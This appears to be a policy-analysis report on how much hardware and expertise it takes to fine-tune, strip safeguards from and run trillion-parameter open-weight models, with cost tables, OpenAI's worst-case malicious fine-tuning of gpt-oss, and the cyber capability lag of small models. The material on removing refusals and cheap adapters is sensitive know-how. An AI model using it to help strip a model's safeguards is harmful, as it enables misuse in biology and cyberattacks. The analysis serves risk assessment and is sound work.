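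Kimi K2 took longest, with about eight months between the model's release and the first description of fast training on a single node, although Moonshot AI wanted people to adapt it. AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the company offered one version specifically to researchers and builders who wanted full control for fine-tuning. A KTransformers recipe followed in the autumn, but Workshop Labs found it buggy, and kostolansky, another member of its team, called the open-source software for big models "surprisingly pretty abysmal".

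The delay doesn't grow with the size of the model. Kimi K3 is the largest and most unusual of the four, yet it had a recipe on its first day because its developer worked with the people who write the training software. Developers have a strong reason to do this, since they want their models to be popular. A cautious developer could instead publish only what people need to run a model, but others can write the missing training code. This happened with Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model with the same kind of attention as K3. Axolotl's *Kimi Linear* explains that the original code could only run the model, so the Axolotl project wrote experimental code for training it.

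The release-day recipe for K3 used 64 GPUs, and someone with a single node would have to do further work. Tools are still improving. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026), published three weeks after K3's release, aims to make reinforcement learning at this scale accessible to researchers and developers. Software for K3 should need little change for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the next new architecture may bring another wait for software support.

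### AI agents as engineers

Much of this engineering consists of reading error messages, changing code and measuring what happens. AI coding agents can do that work, and hobbyists were already using them on very large models in early 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes people running "autoresearch loops" to make such models faster on home machines. In these loops, an agent repeatedly changes a program, measures the result and keeps the change if it helps. One hobbyist got Kimi K2.5 to run at about 1.7 tokens a second on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, so most of the model must have stayed on disk.

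These people were running models, which is easier than training them. But work like Workshop Labs' speedup from 125 to 6,660 tokens a second suits an agent working in a loop, because the agent can measure its progress with a single number. Correctness is harder to measure, but the Miles team's checks are automatic, so an agent could run them after every change.

Agents can also learn from what earlier engineers found out. *sglang kimi k2 k25 optimization*, a set of instructions for coding agents on running Kimi K2 and its successors efficiently, warns that software may appear to support K2 while still assuming 256 experts, as in DeepSeek-V3, instead of 384. This can slow the model down or break specialized code. The file also records a failed attempt to support the 4-bit version, which ended in a memory error. An engineer might need days to discover these problems without the file, and anyone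 can give it to an agent.

Testing doesn't have to be expensive. A hundred hours of debugging on an H200 node would cost about $3,700, and an agent can do some of the work on a smaller model with a similar design. Axolotl's example for Kimi Linear uses about 99 GiB of GPU memory, so it fits on one H200. Running it there would reveal a bug in the new type of attention, but not problems with moving data between nodes.

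These examples show agents taking over parts of the job and using knowledge that only specialists once had, though none shows an agent getting a trillion-parameter model to train without human help. Even before agents, skill was a doubtful long-term safeguard because people share software. With agents, a person may not have to wait for someone else to publish a training recipe.

The company that provides a coding agent could refuse to help with an obviously harmful project, but a request to repair a slow training program looks much the same whatever the training data contains. Open-weight models can also act as coding agents, and nobody can withdraw them after their release.

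### Who has a research engineer

An experienced research engineer would probably find most of these problems routine. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* reports, for example, that training became 42.7 percent slower when the company spread its experts over more GPUs, and that its engineers traced the slowdown to one launch setting. Nous Research notes that polished papers rarely describe this kind of debugging. As a result, large-scale training can look smoother than it is, and the ordinary difficulties in a frustrated account like Workshop Labs' can look unusual.

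Plenty of organizations employ people who do this work, including Applied Compute and Workshop Labs, which are much smaller than the leading AI developers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, writes its own low-level training code. Cursor's *Mixture-of-Kittens* reports that this code made production training 1.41 times as fast. People outside companies have the skill too. Jiang is a doctoral researcher at Aalto University in Finland, and ScienceOne-AI's guide came partly from a Chinese state research institute. Governments can hire such people or pay contractors.

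Even a company that can write its own training code can find it worthwhile to pay someone else to keep a trillion-parameter model running. For example, Cursor trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted reinforcement learning, according to a message from Moonshot AI that Willison quotes.

Individuals and small groups without a background in machine learning are the least likely to have this skill, and the argument from size is mainly about them. A missing recipe or a confusing error could still end their attempts, although an agent now makes that less likely. But to sell access to an altered model, the commercial host that Hadley worried about needs staff who can run a very large model across many GPUs, and people who can do that already have most of the skill needed to train one.

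## Which changes still need a large cluster?

Making a very large model much more capable still takes a cluster, or a managed training service that has one. Changing its tone or which requests it refuses takes far less hardware, often a single node. The table ranks five changes by the hardware they need for a model with roughly 400 billion to a trillion parameters.

| Change | What decides the hardware | Typical hardware |
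|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | The computer can change one weight matrix at a time, without a training run. | Disk space for the files, plus a machine that can run the model if the editor has to examine it first |
| Small adapter that alters tone or willingness | The fixed weights have to be within reach, but hundreds or thousands of examples can be enough. | One node, or one server with gaming cards and a lot of host memory |
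| Supervised training that adds knowledge | Facts take up room in the weights, so more text needs a bigger adapter or an update to every weight. | 2 to 32 nodes |
| Reinforcement learning that adds skill | The model has to write many thousands of answers while it trains. | 8 to 32 nodes |
| Continued training of all weights | Training keeps up to 16 bytes per weight and works through billions of tokens. | 16 nodes or more, for days or weeks |

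The order has exceptions. A short reinforcement-learning run on a narrow task can cost less than supervised training on a large dataset, for example.

### How much a small adapter can learn

Hardware needs differ most between changes that fit in an adapter and changes that require updating every weight. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, describes experiments on when an adapter is enough. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model, both in full and with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512. It used an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset for supervised fine-tuning, and math problems for reinforcement learning. Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA work best at different learning rates, so the team searched for the best rate in each case.

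On small and medium datasets, high-rank LoRA adapters learned as much from each example as full-parameter fine-tuning did. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. Adapters that covered only the attention layers did worse than adapters on the rest of the network, even with the same number of weights. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full-parameter fine-tuning, though both methods did best with small ones.

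Thinking Machines explains the results by how much information an adapter can hold. Earlier research found that models can store about 2 bits per weight. Memorizing a typical training text takes about 1 bit per token. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the model gets one score per answer, so it learns about 1 bit from each answer, regardless of its length. One of the math experiments used 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which comes to about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights, far more than it needs to store that much information, and it did as well as full-parameter training.

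The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what larger jobs would need. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 19 billion tokens that Nous Research made for its Hermes 4 models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages whose main training stage used 974 billion tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a version of DeepSeek-V3 that learned to reason from 5.3 million scored answers.

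| Job | Information, at most | Adapter weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 10 million bits | 5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 5.3 million bits | 2.7 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Hermes 4's dataset | 19 billion bits | 9.5 billion |
| The Indian-language model's main stage | 974 billion bits | 487 billion |

Rank-1 adapters on all of DeepSeek-V3's routed experts have about 411 million weights, which is plenty for the first two jobs. Hermes 4's dataset would need a much larger adapter, which would take 152 gigabytes at 16 bytes per weight, compared with 6.5 terabytes for training all of Llama 3.1 405B. The last job would need more adapter weights than Llama 3.1 405B has in total, so an adapter would save nothing. These size requirements are upper limits, because a model can learn what is useful in a text without memorizing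 every word.

Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports the same pattern with a 4-billion-parameter model, for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on small amounts of data. The experiments Thinking Machines describes in most detail used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. The Kimi K3 run on 64 GPUs suggests that small adapters also work in much larger models, although it included no full-parameter run for comparison.

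### Why reinforcement learning takes more machines

Even if reinforcement learning needs only a tiny adapter, the model still has to generate answers, and this accounts for most of the hardware demand. A model that gains 1 bit from an answer of several thousand tokens learns about a thousand times less per token than in supervised fine-tuning, so it has to generate a lot of text, one token at a time.

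*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the resources used in each stage of training the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit. In the main reinforcement-learning run for the 32-billion-parameter model, generating answers took 68,500 GPU-hours and training on them took 27,400.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) shows why generation is so slow. In the longer of its two reinforcement-learning stages, the 30-billion-parameter model spent 87 percent of each step generating answers. The answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384, and those took up most of the time. This stage used 1,697 GPU-hours for that model and a smaller one, compared with 327 for all their supervised and preference training. (Preference training shows a model pairs of better and worse answers.)

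Reinforcement learning doesn't always use the most compute. The earlier stage for the same Cantonese models took only 11 and 33 GPU-hours. The Indian-language model's final 40-step run took 763 GPU-hours on H200s, while its supervised fine-tuning took about 17,200. The compute that reinforcement learning needs depends on how many answers the model has to write and how long they are.

Updating all the weights of a very large model with reinforcement learning still needs a large cluster. *Training DeepSeek 671b*, a guide for the open-source training library verl, gives a minimum of 96 Nvidia H20 GPUs for DeepSeek-V3, using the version with 96 gigabytes of memory. The GPUs are spread across twelve nodes and have 9.2 terabytes of memory in total. Offloading uses another 1.6 terabytes of host memory in each node. In verl's test, a training step took 1,700 seconds, including 1,050 seconds to generate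 answers, even though the answers averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens.

Feng and Bertoncini don't say how many GPUs Applied Compute used to update all of Kimi K3's weights, but we can estimate the number from their description. The 16-bit weights, a 32-bit copy and Adam's two 16-bit averages take 10 bytes per parameter, or 28 terabytes. A B300 node with 2 to 4 terabytes of host memory has 4.3 to 6.3 terabytes in total, so training needs at least five to seven nodes, not counting memory for activations. Two more nodes generated the answers, using the 4-bit weights. That makes 56 to 72 GPUs, which would rent for about $12,500 to $16,100 a day. The real number was probably higher, because long coding tasks produce a lot of activations.

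In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate answers don't have to be near the ones that train the model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.5 this way, with generation spread over clusters in the United States and Europe. After each step, the training cluster uploaded only the changes to the weights to ordinary cloud storage. Cursor updated every weight, but each change was so small that together they compressed to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Someone who can't rent a whole cluster in one place could therefore rent the generating nodes elsewhere.

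### Long training on every weight

When the training data runs to billions of tokens, computation becomes an obstacle as well as memory. Nous Research trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 56 billion tokens, about three passes through its dataset. That takes 5,600 times as much computation as training on ten million tokens. The job used 192 B200s for 71,616 GPU-hours, or about 16 days. A single node of eight B200s would have needed more than a year, even if the job had fit in its memory.

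Continued pretraining, in which a finished model reads large amounts of new text or code much as it did in its original training, has the same problem. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, used it in 2026 to improve Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report how long each stage ran and on how many GPUs, which gives these totals:

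| Stage | B200s in use | Duration | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 12 days | 36,300 |
| Preference training | 64 | 16 hours | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 240 to 256 | 8 days | 50,500 |

Thirty-two of the GPUs in the last row ran other models that graded the answers. So a project that trains a model on open-ended work, such as legal research, may also need hardware for the grading models.

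The final run is also only part of the expense. Chen and colleagues put it at under $450,000, but they estimate that the whole program, including staff, experts and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million. Development accounted for 82 percent of Olmo 3's GPU-hours. A developer can skip much of that work by copying a published recipe, but probably not when teaching a model a skill for which no recipe exists.

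### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement-learning software and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPUs, and could collect specialist data. At the November 2026 median price, one million dollars rents an eight-GPU H100 node for more than three and a half years.

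The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The model had a web browser for the biology training, and a browser and a terminal for the cybersecurity training. The altered model no longer refused requests, and its biology scores rose substantially, but it still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model at the time, by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

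The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints in the simulated computer networks, which were harder. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points.

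Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing questions and to its use of the browser. Neither could help much in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused the test questions and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time. So the large budget mostly made the model more willing to answer and better at using a tool. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

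These results are only a partial guide to models with a trillion parameters or more. Many of the failures in cybersecurity came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. Larger and newer models have fewer of these problems. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, cites a British and American government test in which Kimi K3, without any such training, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. The scores come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but an attacker who starts with Kimi K3 starts much further ahead.

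Larger models may also gain more from the same training. Ai2 trained Llama 3.1 at three sizes with one recipe, and its *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved math scores more at 405 billion parameters than at 70 or 8 billion. Feng and Bertoncini found that Kimi K3 learned a difficult coding task in 50 steps, within a day, as well as a model of about 300 billion parameters had in several days. This also suggests that larger models gain more, but it is only one task, tested at a company that sells such training.

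Training a larger model also costs the attacker more per token. Kimi K3 uses about twenty times as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-120b, so the same budget pays for roughly a twentieth as many training tokens. A million dollars would still pay for a lot of training, since it is more than twice what Thomson Reuters spent on its final run.

Wallace and colleagues also say they may have underestimated the risk because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their comparison also slightly overstates the safety of other open-weight models, because they gave none of those models the same training.

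### Who has changed models this large

At least five organizations have published details of their own altered versions of models with more than 400 billion parameters.

| Altered model | Original | Type of change | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 405B (Nous Research, August 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | supervised and preference training | 128 GPUs for 16 hours |
| Tülu 3 405B (Ai2, January 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | supervised, preference and reinforcement learning | 256 H100s, including 46 hours of reinforcement learning |
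| R1 1776 (Perplexity, February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | answers on censored political topics | Nvidia's NeMo training software |
| Hermes 4 405B (Nous Research, August 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | supervised training of all weights | 192 B200s for 16 days |
| Composer 2 (Cursor, March 2026) | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, all weights | B300s for training, GPUs in three regions |
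| Coding agent (Applied Compute, August 2026) | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | reinforcement learning, all weights | B300s for a day |

The two Hermes runs show how much the cost of similar work on the same model can vary. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2,086 GPU-hours, which would cost about $8,200 at today's median price for H100s. Hermes 4 took 34 times as many hours on faster GPUs because Nous Research wanted the model to learn long reasoning from a much larger dataset. Nous Research estimates that keeping some of the weights in host memory reduced the training efficiency of the Hermes 3 run by 45 percent.

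Ai2's run was unusual in spending more time on training than on generation. In each round, 16 GPUs generated answers for about 550 seconds, and the other 240 trained for about 1,500. Training a dense model this large takes a lot of arithmetic, and the questions were mostly math problems with fairly short solutions. The 46 hours reported in *Tülu 3* cover the whole stage. Ai2 wanted to continue because scores were still rising, but it ran out of computing time, so even a well-equipped research institute can reach its limit at this size.

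The table overrepresents organizations with clusters, because they have a reason to publish their work and a record-setting model attracts more attention than an adapter trained on a rented node. It leaves out smaller projects, such as the adapter on Hugging Face for a 405-billion-parameter model, which took eight GPUs to train. Hadley reports in CTC Sentinel that people have also removed the safeguards from models of this size.

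### Is willingness really cheaper than ability?

Thomson Reuters provides the best test of this claim because it made both kinds of change to the same model. Before the main training, Chen and colleagues adjusted Qwen3.5's values to match a written constitution. This took 210 GPU-hours on up to 64 B200s, which would cost about $1,700 at the November median price. The main training, which aimed to improve the model's professional work, took 87,842 GPU-hours, more than 400 times as many.

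| Test, score in percent | Original model | After the change in values | After the main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Legal work, average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial safety testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

The low-compute change greatly altered the model's political answers and barely moved its average score on legal work, but it made the model much worse at legal agent tasks and adversarial safety tests. The compute-heavy training repaired most of that damage and raised the legal average by almost six points, though coding ended up four points below where it started. Some of the further gain in neutrality came from more training on values, so the two changes are not completely separate.

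Perplexity, an AI search company, made a similar change to what DeepSeek-R1 would discuss. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the altered model answers questions on topics the Chinese government censors and still reasons well. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reports a dataset of 40,000 prompts. If each example had 1,000 tokens, the dataset would have 40 million tokens, and one pass would take a single H100 about six hours of arithmetic, not counting the memory problem. Nous Research's 56 billion tokens are 1,400 times as many.

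With the more expensive training, Cursor's Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on the company's own coding test, compared with 36.0 for the original Kimi K2.5. Both the model's average score and its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts rose during Cursor's run. The second increase suggests that the model learned to solve new problems, and did not only become more reliable at things it could already do, as some researchers suspect of reinforcement learning. The gains on public tests were less even. Composer 2 clearly beat Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench, but on a multilingual software test it scored 73.7 percent, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot AI reports for the original.

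Improving a skill can be cheap when the model can already do part of the task and a program can check the answers. Both conditions held when Fireworks AI taught Kimi K3 to do much better at a number puzzle for around $65, and when the 64-GPU run improved its math scores in half a day. Adding broad knowledge, or skill at long tasks that are hard to grade, takes weeks on a cluster.

So the claim holds for large gains in ability, but "expensive" here means hundreds of thousands of dollars for a final run and perhaps millions for the work leading up to it. Few individuals or small groups can pay that, while many companies and nearly all governments can. The hardware barrier is also less useful when the original model is already very capable, because someone who wants help with a task that Kimi K3 can do but refuses to do doesn't need to make the model more capable.

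## Does running the altered model bring the barrier back?

Running the altered model brings the barrier back for people who want to use a very large model heavily. Someone who only wants a few answers can run a trillion-parameter model at home and wait several minutes for each one, but running hundreds of copies at once requires data-center GPUs. One person can pay to change a model and share the result, but each user then has to pay to run it or find someone else who will.

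### Paying once and paying every time

If someone spends $250 to train an adapter for Kimi K3 through a managed service, then publishes it and a thousand people download it, the training costs 25 cents per person. Sharing the adapter doesn't make the model cheaper to run. The altered model has as many weights as the original, or slightly more if the adapter stays separate, so it needs about the same memory and arithmetic for every token.

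A heavy user soon spends more on running the model than on the training. Willison notes that seven companies offered Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day Moonshot AI released the weights. Most charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, $250 buys about 17 million output tokens, which one copy of the model would produce in eight days at 24 tokens a second.

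### What loads a model and what serves it well

A node of eight B300s can load Kimi K3's roughly 1.5 terabytes of weights, with about 0.8 terabytes left for working memory. But Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), according to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*. There are good technical reasons for the gap, although Fireworks sells access to the model by the token and so has a reason to make running your own copy sound difficult.

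Each user's conversation needs its own memory, because 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers store a record of every token in it. A group of 64 B300s needs only one copy of the weights, which leaves 16.9 terabytes for conversations. That is about 21 times as much as a single node has left, with eight times the hardware.

A larger cluster also makes better use of each GPU. To generate a token, the GPUs have to read all the weights that the token uses from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If several users' tokens need the same expert at the same moment, the GPUs can read its weights once for all of them. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, so with 64 conversations in progress, each expert gets only about one token per step on average, and few reads are shared. Raising that average to a hundred tokens takes 5,600 conversations. A single B300 node would have only about 140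 megabytes of memory for each conversation, which isn't much for a model that accepts texts of a million tokens.

The advice to use 64 accelerators therefore makes sense for a business with many customers. A single user can run the model on far less hardware, but each answer costs more or takes longer.

### Trillion-parameter models at home

Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* describes a hobbyist who ran the 600-gigabyte Kimi K2.5 at about 4 tokens a second on a workstation with one RTX 3060, a gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The workstation stored the model in 768 gigabytes of second-hand Optane memory, which is two or three times slower than ordinary memory but much cheaper to buy used. Intel has discontinued Optane, so few people could copy this machine.

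The 128-gigabyte Mac that ran the same model at 1.7 tokens a second instead read the experts from its SSD as each token needed them, according to Willison. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the processor has to wait for data even when the drive is fast.

Kimi K3 has also run on a home machine with 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090s, according to Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*. The weights were compressed to roughly 2 bits each. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a short summary on a small website and the standard speed test crashed. At 2 bits, the weights take up at least 700 gigabytes, so part of the model may have been on disk. Compressing a model this far also makes it less accurate.

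The next table compares these machines with a faster home setup and two data-center services. The times cover generating the response but not processing the user's request.

| Setup | Model | Tokens per second | 2,000-token answer | Writing a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac laptop, 128 GB | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7 | 20 minutes | 6.8 days |
| Workstation with used Optane, one RTX 3060 | Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 8 minutes | 2.9 days |
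| 768 GB of ordinary memory, two RTX 5090s | Kimi K3 at about 2 bits | 4 | 8 minutes | 2.9 days |
| Two Mac Studios, 512 GB each | Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 | 2 minutes | 19 hours |
| H200s shared by many users, speed for each | Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 83 seconds | 12 hours |
| Commercial service tuned for speed | Kimi K2.5 | 340 | 6 seconds | 49 minutes |

The two Mac Studios cost about $10,000 each, and each holds part of the model. Baseten's *How we built the fastest Kimi K2.5 on Artificial Analysis* describes the fastest service, which uses a small extra model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks those guesses together.

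At 2 to 4 tokens a second, a 2,000-token answer takes 8 to 17 minutes. That is slow for a conversation but bearable for someone with a few important questions. Reasoning models may write many thousands of tokens before answering, which could take hours.

Running a very large model at home can be slower than changing it. The home machine with two gaming cards trained an adapter for Kimi K2 at 47 tokens a second, so a thousand examples of 512 tokens each took about three hours. Writing the same amount of text at 4 tokens a second takes a day and a half. The main reason for the difference is that a model writes its answer one token at a time, though the training machine also had more and faster memory.

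### A few answers or many agents

An AI agent works on a task in many steps, each time writing a command or some code, reading the result and deciding what to do next. At 2 to 4 tokens a second, a job in which it writes a million tokens takes three to six days, and a mistake on the first day may not show until the third.

Agents also read much more than they write. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks, it allows each attempt up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that such an attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The DeepSeek price is about a cent per million tokens, so most of the tokens were probably text that the agent had already read and the service had kept in memory. A home machine could keep that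 text too, but if the agent had to write even 1 percent of the 100 million tokens, the attempt would still take three to six days.

Home hardware is too slow to run many agents at once. A hundred agents that each write a million tokens a day would together need almost 1,160 tokens a second, which would take about 290 machines like the Optane workstation.

A data center does this much more efficiently. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* reports that each H200 produces 1,059 tokens a second when each user gets 24 a second. At that rate, a node of eight could serve about 350 agents at once, so the hundred agents would finish in half a day on one node. The node rents for $885 a day. If SemiAnalysis counts tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, the node could serve fewer agents.

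Ten thousand agents with the same workload would need about 14 nodes, costing roughly $12,400 a day. Hardware still limits how many agents someone can run, because twice as many agents need about twice as many GPUs, even though copying the weights is free.

Less reliable models need more attempts, which also increases the hardware required. In the British and American governments' joint test, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two closed models succeeded in six and seven (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). At these rates, Kimi K3 would need about ten attempts per success and the best closed models fewer than two, although one success in ten is too few to estimate Kimi K3's rate precisely.

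### Rented nodes and hosted models

Renting works well for occasional use. Someone with an altered copy of Kimi K3 could rent a B300 node for $75 an hour, or around $300 for four hours, and download the weights in about 20 minutes over a fast ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Even long agent tasks can be affordable. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report spending about $1,000 on computing for a long security task with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's later model. The same money would rent an H200 node for 27 hours.

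Running the model permanently costs much more. At the median November price, 64 B300s cost about $14,300 a day, or $5.2 million a year. A company with thousands of paying customers can afford that, and each customer pays for only a small share of the machines.

Hosts of altered models can share costs in the same way, and only the host then needs the hardware. CyberScoop reports that sellers already market uncensored AI services online, usually built from open-source models and other tools. The security company Rapid7 describes this market as far less mature and stable than the legitimate one.

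A service that runs the altered model for customers is easier to stop than a training run because it has to stay online. Training an adapter may take a few hours on a rented machine, and by the time anyone investigates, the customer has left with the file. A host needs machines, payments and a way for customers to reach it for months. A cloud provider or the police can interrupt any of these, although a host in a country that tolerates it may be safe from both. Customers also have to trust the host with their requests, and those planning a crime have reason to worry about who reads what they send.

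Moonshot AI has some legal control over large hosts through its license. According to Willison, a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months needs a separate agreement before making commercial use of Kimi K3 or anything derived from it. Smaller businesses don't need one, and a criminal host would presumably ignore the license.

Some people may not need an altered model. AISI encountered few refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on cybersecurity tasks. If the unaltered model already does what someone wants, they can use it through any ordinary host at the normal price, though the host can monitor its customers and close their accounts.

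### Models that fit on one gaming card

The simplest way to avoid the hardware barrier is to use a smaller model. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, so one gaming card can hold it and generate text quickly. The same card can train an adapter for it.

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that could run on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still the latest estimate for consumer hardware in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject.

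Epoch AI compared scores on four general tests of ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 percent about seven months later, in July 2025. But Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

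Larger open models trail the best models of the time by less. Epoch AI estimated their average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026. Having to fit on one gaming card therefore added roughly 3 to 9 months to the lag in 2025. This comparison is rough because the estimates use different tests.

Other evidence suggests longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public ones but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If both are right, a model about as capable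 as GPT-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 about two years after GPT-5.2's release, twice the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate.

A large-memory laptop can run a better model than a gaming card can. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open model for a 128-gigabyte MacBook scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Kimi K3 scored 57 when it came out. Apple's largest laptop had the same amount of memory in both years, so the gain came from better models and compression. The 2026 laptop model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fits only after heavy compression, and its score of 47 probably comes from tests of the full version.

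### The lag in cybersecurity

AISI's July 2026 analysis compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with earlier closed models and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

The lower end of the range comes from 70 separate tasks, graded from beginner to expert. With five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models from February 2026, four months before its release. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark connects the larger gap to a broader weakness of open models, arguing that they can look strong on the surface but sometimes deal less well with unfamiliar problems.

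Estimates for the newer GLM-5.3 differ. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares it with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, treat it as similar to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. The estimates may differ because Barry uses a combined score, while Fasano and colleagues emphasize one ability that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview share. Fasano and colleagues also work at Anthropic, which competes with open models.

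None of the models in these tests fits on a gaming card. GLM-5.2 takes up about 380 gigabytes at 4 bits, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up more than twice that. If models small enough for one trail large models by another 3 to 9 months in cybersecurity, roughly as they did on general tests, they would reach the level of today's frontier models in 7 to 16 months. These studies did not measure that directly.

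### What the delay is worth

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that protect software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important programs before attackers had comparable models. If attackers are limited to small models, defenders get several more months to write fixes and persuade people to install them.

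The delay helps defenders only if they have access to the better model and a practical way to use it. Software companies can repair a program within months, but equipment that its owners rarely update stays vulnerable however long the delay is. The delay also protects only against attackers who can't rent a node or find a host. A well-funded group can use the large open model as soon as it comes out.

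Judging by AISI's results for larger open models, someone who chooses a small model gives up more reliability on long tasks than on short ones. One wrong step can ruin a thirty-step task, while a short question answered wrongly can be tried again. A small model can also store fewer specialized facts in its weights. In return, it is fast and private, and its user can run it as often as they like for the price of electricity.

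How much the user loses depends on the task. If last year's best model could already do it, a small model a year behind probably can too. Epoch AI estimates that models running on a single gaming card would match the general ability of April 2026's best models between October 2026 and April 2027. Catching up could take longer in cybersecurity, because AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.
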